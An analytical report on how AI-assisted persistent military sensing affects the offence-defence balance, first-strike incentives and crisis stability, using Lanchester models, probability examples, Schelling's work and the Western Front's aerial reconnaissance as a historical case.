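# Offence, Defence and First Strike When Persistent AI Sensing Makes Forces Hard to Hide

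## The question and its terms

Persistent sensing is observation with gaps too short for a target to move or act unseen. Armed forces pursue it with satellites, drones, ground radars and listening devices on the seabed. They increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the data, because the sensors collect far more than human analysts can review. No state has persistent sensing everywhere, but in some places, above all along the front line in Ukraine, armies have come close enough to it that a tank or a large group of soldiers can rarely stay hidden for long. Strategists disagree about who gains from this.

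They disagree because the same sensors can help a state both stop an invasion and carry out a first strike. An army that means to invade must first gather troops, vehicles and fuel, and a defender who spots the build-up can shell it before it moves. On that reasoning, good sensors discourage invasion. But they also locate an enemy's missile launchers, parked aircraft and headquarters, and a state that knows where all of these are may be able to destroy them in one strike.

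*Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes this problem in the Baltic States. It argues that NATO's troops there make the alliance's promise of defence more credible, but the easier they are to see, the more an opponent may gain by hitting them first and seizing territory quickly. It recommends keeping a credible force forward and adding dispersed units that are hard to detect.

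### The balance and the first strike

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with holding or protecting them, at a given level of spending. The theory goes back to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls the classic work on the topic. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need forces worth $30 billion to break through, the ratio is three. A new sensor that raises the attacker's cost to $50 billion raises the ratio to five, which shifts the balance towards defence.

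Attackers nearly always need more than defenders do, so when Van Evera calls a period "offense dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual.

The words "at a given level of spending" matter because the answer can change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models to suggest that extra investment on both sides favours the attacker when forces are small and the defender when they are large. In an invasion, for example, two small armies on a long border leave gaps that the attacker can move through, and these gaps close as both armies grow. If AI works like an increase in the size of both forces, its effect may depend on how densely forces already covered the front.

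Scholars also use "the balance" to mean several other things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists some of them from writing on computer attacks: the likelihood of conflict, the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, and the leverage a weak state gains by threatening a stronger one. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. This report keeps the narrow meaning of taking or destroying versus holding or protecting, and uses separate terms for the likelihood of war.

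First-strike advantage is how much better off a side is if it attacks first than if the other side attacks first. Van Evera treats it as a consequence of easy conquest. Suppose a surprise attack turns a two-to-one inferiority into a two-to-one superiority. If an attacker needs three to one to conquer, the surprise achieves little, since neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half to one, the surprise decides the war. So on his account a strong defence should calm a crisis.

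That holds if one balance covers all the forces on each side, but different forces can have different balances. Suppose two neighbours have equal armies and equal sensors. At the border, drones spot any column that forms up, and artillery breaks it before it reaches the enemy's trenches, so the front strongly favours the defender. Behind the front, each state keeps 50 transporter erector launchers (TELs), vehicles that carry, raise and fire missiles. Each TEL carries four missiles, which makes 200 a side, and the sensors locate every TEL. Suppose also that a missile destroys its target four times in five. The state that fires first can send two missiles at each enemy launcher, using half its stock, and on average it leaves the enemy with two launchers and eight missiles. If it waits, the enemy may fire first and reduce it to the same number. Both governments therefore have a reason to fire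 first, even though neither army can advance.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the attacker finding most of the launchers. It also depends on the missiles being vulnerable on the ground, since their owner would not be under the same pressure to use them early if the attacker could shoot them down only in flight.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Strategic stability, a term used mostly for nuclear rivals, also requires that neither side face strong pressure to build more weapons. Both can hold even where destruction is easy. No state can protect its cities well against nuclear missiles, but an attacker gains nothing by striking first if the victim has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

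### What AI adds to the kill chain

Militaries call the steps of an attack the "kill chain": finding a target, identifying it, tracking it, hitting it and checking the result. If any step fails, the attack fails. If each of the five succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about six times in ten. If one step works only a third of the time, the chain succeeds at most a third of the time, however good the other steps are. This is a reason for caution about any claim that rests only on better ways of finding targets.

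Software has its clearest advantage in finding things. Programs trained on example pictures scan satellite and drone images for vehicles, and similar programs pick out an engine or a propeller in hours of recorded sound. In 2021, the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* judged that machine learning was better and much faster than people at finding items hidden in clutter. AI also helps with cueing, in which one sensor directs another. For example, a radar satellite scans a wide area at low resolution and flags a suspicious patch, and software then sends a drone with a high-resolution camera to inspect it. Without the cue, the drone would spend most of its flight searching empty fields.

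Identification is harder, because it means telling a launcher from a timber lorry or a plywood copy. Programs that learn from examples do worst on cases the examples left out. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn gives the example of software that recognises a tank in plain view on a sunny day but may miss the same tank in fog, in snow or half behind a tree. Recognition has improved since he wrote, but an enemy can still look for conditions missing from the training pictures.

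Fusion, the combining of data from many sensors, is the main remedy for decoys. A plywood launcher may fool a camera, but it has no warm engine and sends no radio signals, so an infrared sensor and a radio receiver together can expose it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, treats "hiding versus finding" as one of the four competitions. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team points out that fusion is limited because it is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method guarantees an exact answer in reasonable time once the problem is large.

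That limit applies to the worst case. A commander rarely needs the exact answer, and a good guess may come quickly. The limit matters when an opponent tries to make the problem as hard as possible, for instance with hundreds of cheap decoys, which seems to be the situation the RAND team has in mind.

AI improves tracking by saving time. If a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, it may be anywhere within ten kilometres of its last sighting after fifteen minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After one minute, the area is about 1.4 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so even a modest cut in the delay shrinks it a good deal. Software shortens the delay by matching the vehicle that one drone lost with the vehicle that the next drone picks up, but the drones have to pass that information on. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*,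 advises the US military to presume that its connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. Where he is right, tracks will have gaps, and the delay may be closer to fifteen minutes than to one.

Before a military can strike a target, people have to decide that it is worth a weapon and choose the weapon. US Army War College's *Fighting with Data* (2026) describes older command systems in which staff collect, correlate and interpret information by hand, one stage after another. AI-enabled systems move much of that work to machines. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war on Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons for a mission. The total shows how much an AI-assisted staff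 can process. It is weaker evidence about how well such a staff can find hidden forces, because many targets in any country are buildings, which don't move.

The attacker checks the result of a strike with the same recognition software, which compares pictures from before and after. A burnt decoy can look much like a burnt launcher, so the software may repeat an earlier identification mistake and falsely report success. An attacker who is counting on having destroyed everything would find this error hard to notice.

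Both attackers and defenders can use every step in the chain. Kallenborn notes that the tools that help an attacker find weak points also help a defender see the attacker coming and prepare an ambush.

### Surviving without concealment

Concealment means that the enemy does not detect or recognise a force. Cover means physical protection, such as trenches, tunnels and silos, which works even when the enemy knows the force's exact position. The distinction matters here because AI sensing makes concealment harder but does not weaken cover.

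A force can still survive after the enemy finds it. If it is mobile, it can leave before the weapon arrives. If it is dispersed, each hit destroys less, so an attacker needs ten shots to destroy ten vehicles spread over ten kilometres. Decoys draw the enemy's weapons to the wrong objects without disabling his sensors. All of these measures have drawbacks. A launcher that moves loses the protection of its tunnel and exposes its engine heat, and a dispersed army cannot easily mass to attack. An enemy may be content to impose these drawbacks. Keeping a launcher in its tunnel all day, unable to fire, is called suppression, and for some purposes it works as well as destroying the launcher.

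Hiders can use AI too. The French institute Ifri (2024) divides the technologies that restore opacity into concealment, transformation and the disruption of sensors. It expects the contest with transparency to stay uneven and to depend on what the main military powers invest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems. In 2019, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks proposed "fog of war machines", meaning automated systems that plan deception. The RAND team uses the same phrase for software that directs decoys, fakes radio traffic and moves troops while no satellite is overhead. So far this is mostly training and theory, which shows what armies intend to try but not that it works against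 a competent enemy.

Even perfect tracking shows only where forces are. *The Illusion of Transparency*, an article on the mixing of military and non-military means in war, separates raw data from usable intelligence and argues that the real difficulty is reading an adversary's intent. A hundred tanks near a border may be an exercise, a bluff or an invasion, and the pictures can be identical for days. Missile launchers are even harder to interpret, because a government that fears attack sends them out of their garages to save them, and one that plans to attack may send them out to fire. Better sensors let the other side detect this movement sooner, but may not help it understand what the movement means.

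Transparency is the degree to which one side can locate and identify the other's forces in time to act, and it varies by place, weather and target. "Concealment is impossible" describes a limiting case, which is useful for reasoning but has no recorded example. The cases from the Western Front of 1914 to today's missile submarines differ in how close they came to it. A country's infantry may be in full view while its submarines are as hard to find as ever, so the question has to be asked separately for each kind of force.

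### Three candidate answers

Many analysts think persistent sensing favours the defender, because an attacker has to move and mass in the open while a defender can stay under cover. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's approach to Taiwan and conclude that drones can help Taiwan by raising an invader's losses, complicating its supply and making it less sure beforehand how a war would go. This depends on cheap procurement, resilient production and changes in doctrine.

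Others expect a stalemate, in which neither side gains. *Obstructive Warfare* (2024) argues that AI sensing will make movement so deadly that armies fall back on fixed positions and fight in and around cities, where more civilians die. A stalemate differs from a defender's advantage once land has changed hands, because a state that has lost a province must attack to get it back, and its own soldiers must then cross open ground. Strong defences can therefore protect a conquest as well as prevent one, which may reward the kind of quick land grab that worries Clingendael. Van Evera would expect the reverse, since in his theory such faits accomplis are more common when conquest is easy. The two views are compatible only if the opening move is easy and later ones are hard.

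The remaining answer is that the side that strikes first gains an advantage. If an enemy can find weapons and destroy them before they fire, both sides have reason to fear waiting. This reasoning is most persuasive for targets that are few, valuable and fragile, such as launchers, aircraft on the ground and ships. Some writers extend it to nuclear forces. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make it possible to find submarines and mobile launchers and so expose them to a counterforce strike, which targets the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Kallenborn is more doubtful about the oceans, because a state would have to run an enormous sensor network and then hit everything it found.

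The technology has to work more reliably for a disarming first strike than for defence. A defender benefits from sensors even if they catch only some of the attacking columns. A disarming strike against nuclear forces needs every step of the kill chain to work against nearly every target at nearly the same moment, because a handful of surviving missiles is enough for a devastating reply.

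## Simple models of what visibility does

Better sensors can speed up killing, give warning of an attack, expose weapons to a disarming strike and make a frightened government less willing to wait. Small models with invented numbers help to separate these effects and identify which quantities matter, but they are unsuitable for predicting real battles.

### Aimed fire and area fire

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battle as two forces wearing each other down at rates that depend on their numbers. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, reviews the family of equations that grew out of this idea. Under aimed fire, every soldier can see an enemy to shoot at, so one side's losses depend only on how many shooters the other side still has. With A attackers and D defenders:

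dA/dt = −bD

dD/dt = −aA

dA/dt is the hourly change in the number of attackers, b is the number of attackers that one defender hits per hour, and a is the number of defenders that one attacker hits per hour. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity, aA² − bD², that stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of kill rate and squared numbers therefore wins, which analysts call the square law. Because numbers are squared, a larger force can offset a much higher kill rate. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team calculates that three times as many American propeller fighters could have offset the nine-to-one lethality edge of Germany's first jet.

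Troops use area fire when they know roughly where the enemy is but cannot see him. Hits increase with both the number of troops firing and the number in the area being shelled, so losses depend on A multiplied by D. As a hidden force thins out, each shell becomes less likely to hit anyone.

S. J. Deitchman combined the two in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). Kisi and Hirose's *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement* (1966) describes a version in which guerrillas fire from a prepared ambush on regular troops in full view. The troops can only fire back blindly into the area where they think the guerrillas are.

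Suppose 100 defenders each hit 0.01 attackers an hour with aimed fire. If the defenders are in the open and visible, and the attackers shoot equally well, just over 100 attackers will win. If the defenders are visible but dug in, and each attacker hits only 0.002 of them an hour, the two sides break even when 0.002A² equals 0.01 × 100², where A is the number of attackers. That gives about 224 attackers.

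If the defenders hide as well as dig in, the attackers use area fire, which hits 0.00002 defenders per shooter-hour for each defender present. Dividing the attackers' loss rate by the defenders' gives dA/dD = 0.01D ÷ 0.00002AD. The D cancels and leaves 500/A, so A² = 2 × 500 × 100 and the attackers need about 316. Concealment adds roughly 90 attackers to the requirement, on top of the 120 or so added by digging in. Sensors can remove the benefit of concealment, but attackers would still need to outnumber entrenched defenders by more than two to one.

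Changing who can see whom gives a wider range of results:

| Situation | Attackers needed to match 100 defenders |
|---|---|
| Both sides visible and in the open | 100 |
| Both sides hidden, both using area fire | 100 |
| Attackers visible, defenders visible but dug in | 224 |
| Attackers visible, defenders hidden | 316 |
| Attackers hidden, defenders visible in the open | 10 |

One-sided visibility matters much more than visibility that affects both sides. If new sensors expose both sides equally, the break-even ratio stays the same, but soldiers die faster. With 100 soldiers on each side, each side loses about one an hour when everybody is visible and about one every five hours when everybody is hidden. The side that stays hidden has the advantage, and it can be the attacker. Deitchman's guerrillas were attacking, and he showed that they could beat defenders who had more troops and better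 weapons. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) applies the same equations to the opposite case, in which the attacker uses area fire against a defender who can aim.

The figure of ten attackers is unrealistic as a forecast. Ten soldiers who together hit 0.1 defenders an hour would need more than 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to hit all 100, and the defenders would have called for help or left long before then.

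Sensors usually find some of a force and miss the rest. Kress describes a version of the equations in which the attacker sees a given share of the defenders and fires blindly at the others. With the numbers above, an attacker who sees a tenth of the dug-in defenders needs about 288 troops instead of 316, one who sees half needs about 248, and one who sees 80% needs about 232. Seeing half the force gives the attacker about three-quarters of what he would gain from seeing all of it. In this kind of fighting, moderately good sensors provide most of the benefit, and persistent sensing adds little.

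This result depends on how much ground the attackers have to shell. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, points out that the strength of unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area the enemy occupies. If the same 100 hidden defenders spread over ten times as much ground, the attackers need 1,000 troops. If a new sensor then reveals every position, the attackers need only 224, and they may also be able to defeat the scattered defenders one group at a time. MacKay therefore advises troops who hide by dispersing to be ready to regroup quickly.

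Attackers are similarly weakened when they arrive in pieces. Under the square law, splitting a force into N equal groups that fight one after another cuts its fighting strength N-fold. If the defenders see the approach roads well enough to make the attackers arrive in four separate waves, the number of attackers needed rises from 224 to 447. Crossing a bridge or a narrow lane through a minefield is worse still. Kress gives the equations for a column in which only the leading vehicle can fire while the whole defending force fires at the column. Against 100 defenders in the open, the attackers would need 5,000.

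Lanchester's equations leave out most of what soldiers do. In the simple version, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes it, two isolated forces fight without reinforcements, and kill rates stay constant for the whole engagement. Kress and MacKay (2025) note in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars* that fighting until one side is completely gone is typically unrealistic. The equations also omit smoke, terrain and small-unit movement, which the political scientist Stephen Biddle considers central to what he calls the "modern system" of fighting.

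The equations have a mixed record of fitting real battles. MacKay reports that they fit the 1943 tank battle of Kursk fairly poorly, and that analysts who let the exponents vary have found values that differ so much between battles that the model is of little use for predicting any one of them. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) fitted Kursk better with a modified version that kept errors on German losses below 0.5%, while the ordinary square law was off by about 7% in the opening phase. But fitting a battle whose daily losses are already known is much easier than forecasting one.

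### Massing under observation

Lanchester's equations start when the two armies are already in contact. Sensors may matter more before that, while the attacker is still gathering troops.

Suppose one brigade, several thousand soldiers, holds a sector of the front. Once its commanders have warning, one more brigade can arrive each day. The attacker takes four days to assemble six brigades opposite. If nobody notices, the attack begins at six to one. If a drone spots the first convoy and the reserves start moving at once, the defender has five brigades by the fourth day, and the ratio is six to five.

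A long-standing rule of thumb is that an attacker needs a local superiority of three to one. With one day's warning, the defender has two brigades and the ratio is exactly three to one. With two days' warning it is two to one, and with three days' warning it is three to two. Two days are therefore enough by this rule, and a satellite that passes only every second day would provide them even if the build-up began just after a pass. Acting on the images is harder. A government that spends two days arguing over whether they show an exercise loses as much time as if the satellite had detected nothing.

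The example assumes that moving brigades takes no effort and carries no risk, which favours the defender. The attacker has sensors too and can hit the reserves on the road. If it stops two of the four arriving brigades, the ratio returns to two to one, and if it stops three, to three to one. But the defender can also shell the assembly areas, and each attacking brigade it breaks up there improves the defender's odds again. Sensors therefore favour the defender here only if its reserves can move under observation more safely than the attacker's columns, or have less far to go.

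### More troops and more sensors

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model a front made up of many such sectors. Their example has ten points where an attack might come. The attacker must outnumber the defender two to one at a point to break through there, and one unit is the most troops that either side can usefully place at a point. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as he can to the limit.

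With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker puts everything at one point, loses 0.2 units breaking through, and gets 0.8 units into the country. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender has half a unit everywhere and the attacker can fit no more than one unit at any point. In this example, growth on both sides starts to favour the defender at about three units each. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that a much more detailed model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produces the same rise and fall.

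The model assumes that the defender cannot anticipate the point of attack, and sensors could change that. To stop a single attacking unit without any warning, the defender needs half a unit at each of the ten points, or five units in total. If he sees the attacker concentrating and can shift troops in time, he needs only half a unit at the right point. Good warning therefore reduces the force he needs by nine-tenths at most, since real reserves have to drive to the right point, as in the brigade example, and an attacker may gather troops where he has no intention of attacking. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Normandy landings of 1944, when a long Allied disinformation campaign led the German army to spread its forces over many possible landing sites.

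Spending on sensors probably has its own scaling pattern, which depends on whether the enemy can locate them. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare a wall along a whole border with a wall along half of it. The full wall is much more than twice as useful, because an attacker can go round the half wall. Ground radars are similar. Suppose ten valleys lead across a border and nine have a radar. If the attacker can locate the radars, he takes the tenth valley, and the nine radars are of little use except to show which valley the defender should guard. If he cannot locate them, they will detect nine attacks in ten. So a partial network is worth far more when its sensors are hidden, and a network the enemy can map may be nearly useless until it is nearly complete.

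### A disarming strike

An attacker on land needs to succeed at one or two points. For a disarming strike the arithmetic is much harsher.

Suppose the enemy has 100 missile launchers and a strike destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
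| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p from 0 to 0.9 gives the attacker almost no chance of destroying every target, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 more than doubles the chance. In the aimed-fire example, by contrast, seeing half the defenders gave most of the benefit. Each of the five steps in the kill chain must work about 99.8% of the time for p to reach 0.99, and 99.98% of the time for it to reach 0.999.

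Firing more missiles makes up for misses but not for launchers the sensors never found. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is at most 0.6%, even with unlimited missiles.

The owner can also build more launchers. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considers a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter attack, where each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles if the state has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Schelling concluded that a treaty limiting both sides to equal numbers of missiles would be more stabilising the higher the limit, which conflicts with the view that arms control is mainly about reduction.

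Missile defence scales differently from a land front. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a defender who spreads interceptors evenly over the incoming missiles. If each missile meets one interceptor that works 80% of the time, on average 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. Increasing missiles and interceptors in proportion therefore helps the attacker, because an airfield or ship can absorb only so many hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors could ever be dense enough to reverse this. They consider it plausible, but far from certain, that defending drones could, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

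The table's results depend mostly on the assumption that launchers survive or die independently, which is probably wrong. Compare two attackers who each destroy 90% of 100 launchers on average. The first makes unrelated mistakes, so about ten launchers typically survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.003%. The second relies on a single image-recognition program to find every launcher. Nine days out of ten the program works perfectly and no launchers survive, so this attacker has a 90% chance of destroying them all. On the tenth day, fog or an unfamiliar camouflage net defeats the program, and all 100 survive.

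This should worry both sides. The owner of the launchers cannot conclude from a 90% average that he is safe. The attacker may learn nothing about the shared failure from his trials, because exercises in the same weather against the same decoys would never reveal it. Suppose his exercises suggest that p is 0.999, but there is a 5% chance of a common fault that would save half the launchers. His chance of destroying every launcher falls only from 90% to 86%, so the plan still looks good. Yet the average number of survivors rises from 0.1 to 2.6, because one time in twenty about 50 launchers are left to fire back. Extra missiles cannot raise his chance of success above 95%. A clever hider will try to create such faults, for instance with the deception software that Burdette and his RAND colleagues describe.

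Nobody can measure p in peacetime, and estimates from real hunts for mobile launchers are disputed. The model also treats each launcher as either safe or destroyed, so it omits what the attacker gains by suppressing launchers without destroying them.

### The fear of being struck first

A government need not expect a clean sweep to be tempted. It may strike because it fears that waiting is worse.

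Suppose a government would lose x by striking first, counting retaliation and everything else, and y by being struck first. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. If it puts the chance of an attack at q, its expected loss is q times y from waiting and x from striking. A government that minimises its expected loss strikes when q is greater than x/y. With x at 20 and y at 100, the threshold is 0.2, so a government that saw a 25% chance of attack would start a war even though it saw a 75% chance that the other side would not attack.

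Schelling states the rule in terms of two possible mistakes. A government that strikes an enemy who would not have attacked loses 20. If it fails to strike an enemy who was about to attack, it loses 100 instead of 20, an extra loss of 80. It should therefore strike when the odds of an attack reach 20 to 80, which is again a probability of 0.2.

Sensors affect x through the disarming strike. Suppose the attacker loses 10 if its strike destroys every launcher and 100 if any survive, the same as if it were struck first. With 100 launchers and p at 0.9, destroying them all is so unlikely that x is about 100 and striking first gains nothing. At 0.99, x is about 67 and the threshold is 0.67. At 0.999, x is about 19 and the threshold is 0.19. With this seemingly small improvement in targeting, the government goes from striking only if it thinks an attack is likely to striking if it thinks the chance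 is about one in five.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear feeds on itself in this situation, as seems natural to expect, when two rational players both understand their predicament. He pictured a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

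He answered that when players calculate, their fears do not multiply. The danger of attack either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, and he let each player have some known chance of attacking for no good reason. If that chance is below one half for both players, they hold back, so if it is 0.2 for each, the danger stays at 0.2. If it is 0.8 for each, both strike at once. If only one player's chance is above one half, the other attacks to forestall him, and the first, knowing this, attacks too.

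Fear spirals once warning systems make mistakes. Schelling considered a system that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A government that becomes more afraid will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by accident, which gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both end up worse off than if they had agreed on less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check whether the other is keeping such an agreement. Better equipment can help by reducing both kinds of error, though Schelling noted that some improvements could lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

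How a government should interpret an alarm depends heavily on how likely it thought an attack was beforehand. Suppose a rival that plans to attack will move its launchers out 95% of the time, and one that doesn't will still do so 10% of the time, as an exercise or a precaution. A government that had put the chance of attack at 1% should raise it to about 9% when it sees the launchers move. One that had started at 5% should raise it to 33%. If both go to war once the chance of attack passes 20%, the first will wait and the second will attack after seeing the same satellite picture.

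Sensors can also lower q. Schelling praised President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal because it would let each side see that the other was not preparing an attack. He also suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. A side that can constantly watch its opponent's launchers sitting in their garages has a reassurance it would lose if it could not find them.

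The simple rule has two weaknesses. Nobody in a crisis knows q, x or y nearly as precisely as these examples assume, and besides striking or waiting, a government can negotiate, raise its alert or send its launchers into the countryside. Dispersal reduces what it would lose if the other side struck first, which lowers y and raises its threshold. But the rival can see the launchers leaving, which may raise the rival's estimate of q.

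## The Western Front, 1914 to 1918

Armies on the Western Front were the first to fight for years under regular observation from the air, which few commanders had expected. *Shooting the Front*, Finnegan's history of Allied air reconnaissance, quotes Ferdinand Foch, the future Allied supreme commander, dismissing flying in 1910 as a sport with no military value. In 1911 Douglas Haig, who would become the British commander-in-chief, called it useless to the army. Both came to rely on it. In 1918 airmen watched the front more closely than ever, yet each side surprised the other and the front moved further than at any time since 1914. Observation alone therefore cannot explain the deadlock of the previous three years.

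### How the front came under observation

By the end of 1914 two roughly parallel lines of trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea, and airmen who had been scouting for marching columns began to photograph the trenches. According to The National Archives' *Aerial photography and the First World War*, the British took perhaps a few hundred photographs in the first six months of the war. Slater's *Aerial Photography*, a study for the Western Front Association, counts more than 19,000 taken during the Battle of the Somme, from July to November 1916, and about 430,000 prints made from them. In the first nine months of 1918 the British made 5,284,826 prints, nearly seven times as many per month as during the Somme.

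These totals count copies, so they partly reflect how many officers had learned to use photographs. The schedule for photographing the front is a better guide to how well the British could see. Weather permitting, they meant to cover the German trenches to a depth of 3,000 yards (2.7 kilometres) every five days, and the zone of the German guns every ten. Before the attack at Messines in June 1917, they photographed the trenches daily and the known gun positions every two days. Even that was far from persistent sensing, since a battalion could arrive and leave between two pictures. In a trial in June 1916, a print reached corps headquarters 49 minutes after the exposure, but Slater points out that the whole process, including ordering the flight, reaching the target and interpreting the picture, took several hours or longer.

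Guns were the most important targets, and armies had other ways of finding them. In flash spotting, observers at different posts each took a bearing on the flash of a gun, and the gun lay where the bearings crossed. When many guns were firing, two observers might see different flashes, so the British linked the posts by telephone to a board of lights and buzzers that showed whether the observers had seen the same flash. Other observers watched from tethered balloons.

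Sound ranging located a gun by recording its noise with a row of microphones. If the sound reached one microphone half a second before it reached another 1,500 metres away, the gun was 170 metres closer to the first, because sound travels about 340 metres a second. The gun therefore lay on a curve that is almost straight at a distance of several kilometres. A second pair of microphones gave a second line, and the gun was where the two crossed. The timing had to be exact, because at eight kilometres an error of a twentieth of a second moved the line sideways by about 90 metres. In early French tests, according to Acoustics Today (2020), the errors were 40 metres in range and 20 metres in bearing. The prevailing westerly wind sometimes carried the sound up over the Allied microphones, but the method worked well in fog, when cameras were useless.

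The British gained most from combining these reports. During the Somme, German gunners stopped relying on strong emplacements. They hid their guns instead, and moved them so often that the lists compiled at British army headquarters went out of date almost at once. The British responded by giving each corps a counter-battery office of about twelve people, which collected reports from every source and could order fire itself. Before the attack on Vimy Ridge in April 1917, the Canadian office located 173 of an estimated 212 German guns. *The Use of wireless at the Battle of Amiens* (Powell, 2013) reports that the British located 95% of the German guns before that battle in August 1918, although the Germans had moved them back about a week earlier.

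Smaller targets took more ingenuity to find. In 1917 a British company commander who could not find a German mortar on the ordinary photographs asked for one taken at dawn. That photograph showed the crew's tracks in the dewy grass, and the British artillery silenced the mortar.

### How a bombardment gave an attack away

In 1915 and 1916, attackers relied on artillery to cut the barbed wire, wreck the trenches and silence the enemy's guns. This made surprise almost impossible, as the historian David Zabecki explains in *Military Developments of World War I* (1914-1918-online).

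Before the main bombardment, crews had to register their guns by firing at a point whose position they knew exactly, measuring how far the shells missed by and applying the correction to later targets. Registering exposed a battery's position, and hundreds of batteries registering in one sector meant that a major attack was coming. The bombardment itself could last for weeks. In the simple massing model, two days' warning was enough to spoil a six-to-one concentration.

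Attacking infantry could usually take the first line of trenches, and often the second, if its commander accepted the losses. By then the leading troops were exhausted and their guns were firing at the limit of their range. Fresh infantry had to walk, and horses had to drag the guns, over ground that the attacker's own shells had churned up. The defender meanwhile brought up reserves by road and rail through the intact country behind his front. He also had working telephones, while the attacker relied on runners, who could take hours to deliver a request for artillery fire, if they survived.

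Some commanders responded to failed attacks with longer bombardments. These destroyed more trenches, but they also gave the defender more time to prepare and left the attacker with worse ground to cross.

Aerial photographs of new roads and ammunition dumps gave defenders further warning, but the bombardment would have alerted them even without aircraft. Attackers lost surprise largely through their own methods, so they could recover some of it by changing those methods, even while enemy aircraft still flew overhead.

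### Surprise under observation

The most important change was predicted fire, which meant hitting a target without firing ranging shots first. Gunners needed the exact positions of the gun and the target, which they got from surveyors and photographs. Barrels differ, so crews also test-fired each one behind the lines, out of the enemy's sight, to measure how fast it fired a shell. Ignoring air resistance, range grows with the square of that speed, so a gun that fires 1% slow drops its shells about 160 metres short at eight kilometres, far enough to miss an enemy battery. Gunners also corrected for the weather on the day. The German version is known as the Pulkowski method, after the captain who developed it.

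Predicted fire was possible only because sensors had become so good. Aerial photography made it harder for an attacker to hide, but it also showed his gunners targets they could hit without warning.

Gunners also had to settle for suppressing the defenders instead of destroying them, which takes far fewer shells. Georg Bruchmüller, a retired German officer recalled in 1914, aimed to stun the defenders for as long as his infantry needed to reach them. His bombardments lasted a few hours, starting with command posts and communications, then turning to the enemy's guns and finally its infantry.

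At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the British combined predicted fire with tanks. According to The Long, Long Trail, tank officers had been pressing for a large raid on undamaged ground, while the staff of a British corps had separately planned a surprise attack using guns that had not fired ranging shots. The army assembled 1,003 guns and 378 tanks. According to History Today's *The Tank and Visions of Future War*, the troops moved up in pitch darkness, and officers had orders to shoot any man caught smoking. The tanks crushed lanes through the wire, so the artillery did not have to cut it and could open fire on the German batteries at the moment of the attack. The historian Tim Travers, writing for Houghton Mifflin, credits the plan with complete surprise and gains of two to three miles (three to five kilometres) by nightfall.

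The British had little idea what to do next. The Western Front Association's *The Battle of Cambrai* quotes the historian Woollcombe on the "total strategic vagueness" of the planning. On 30 November the Germans counterattacked and took back much of the ground. Each side lost more than 40,000 men.

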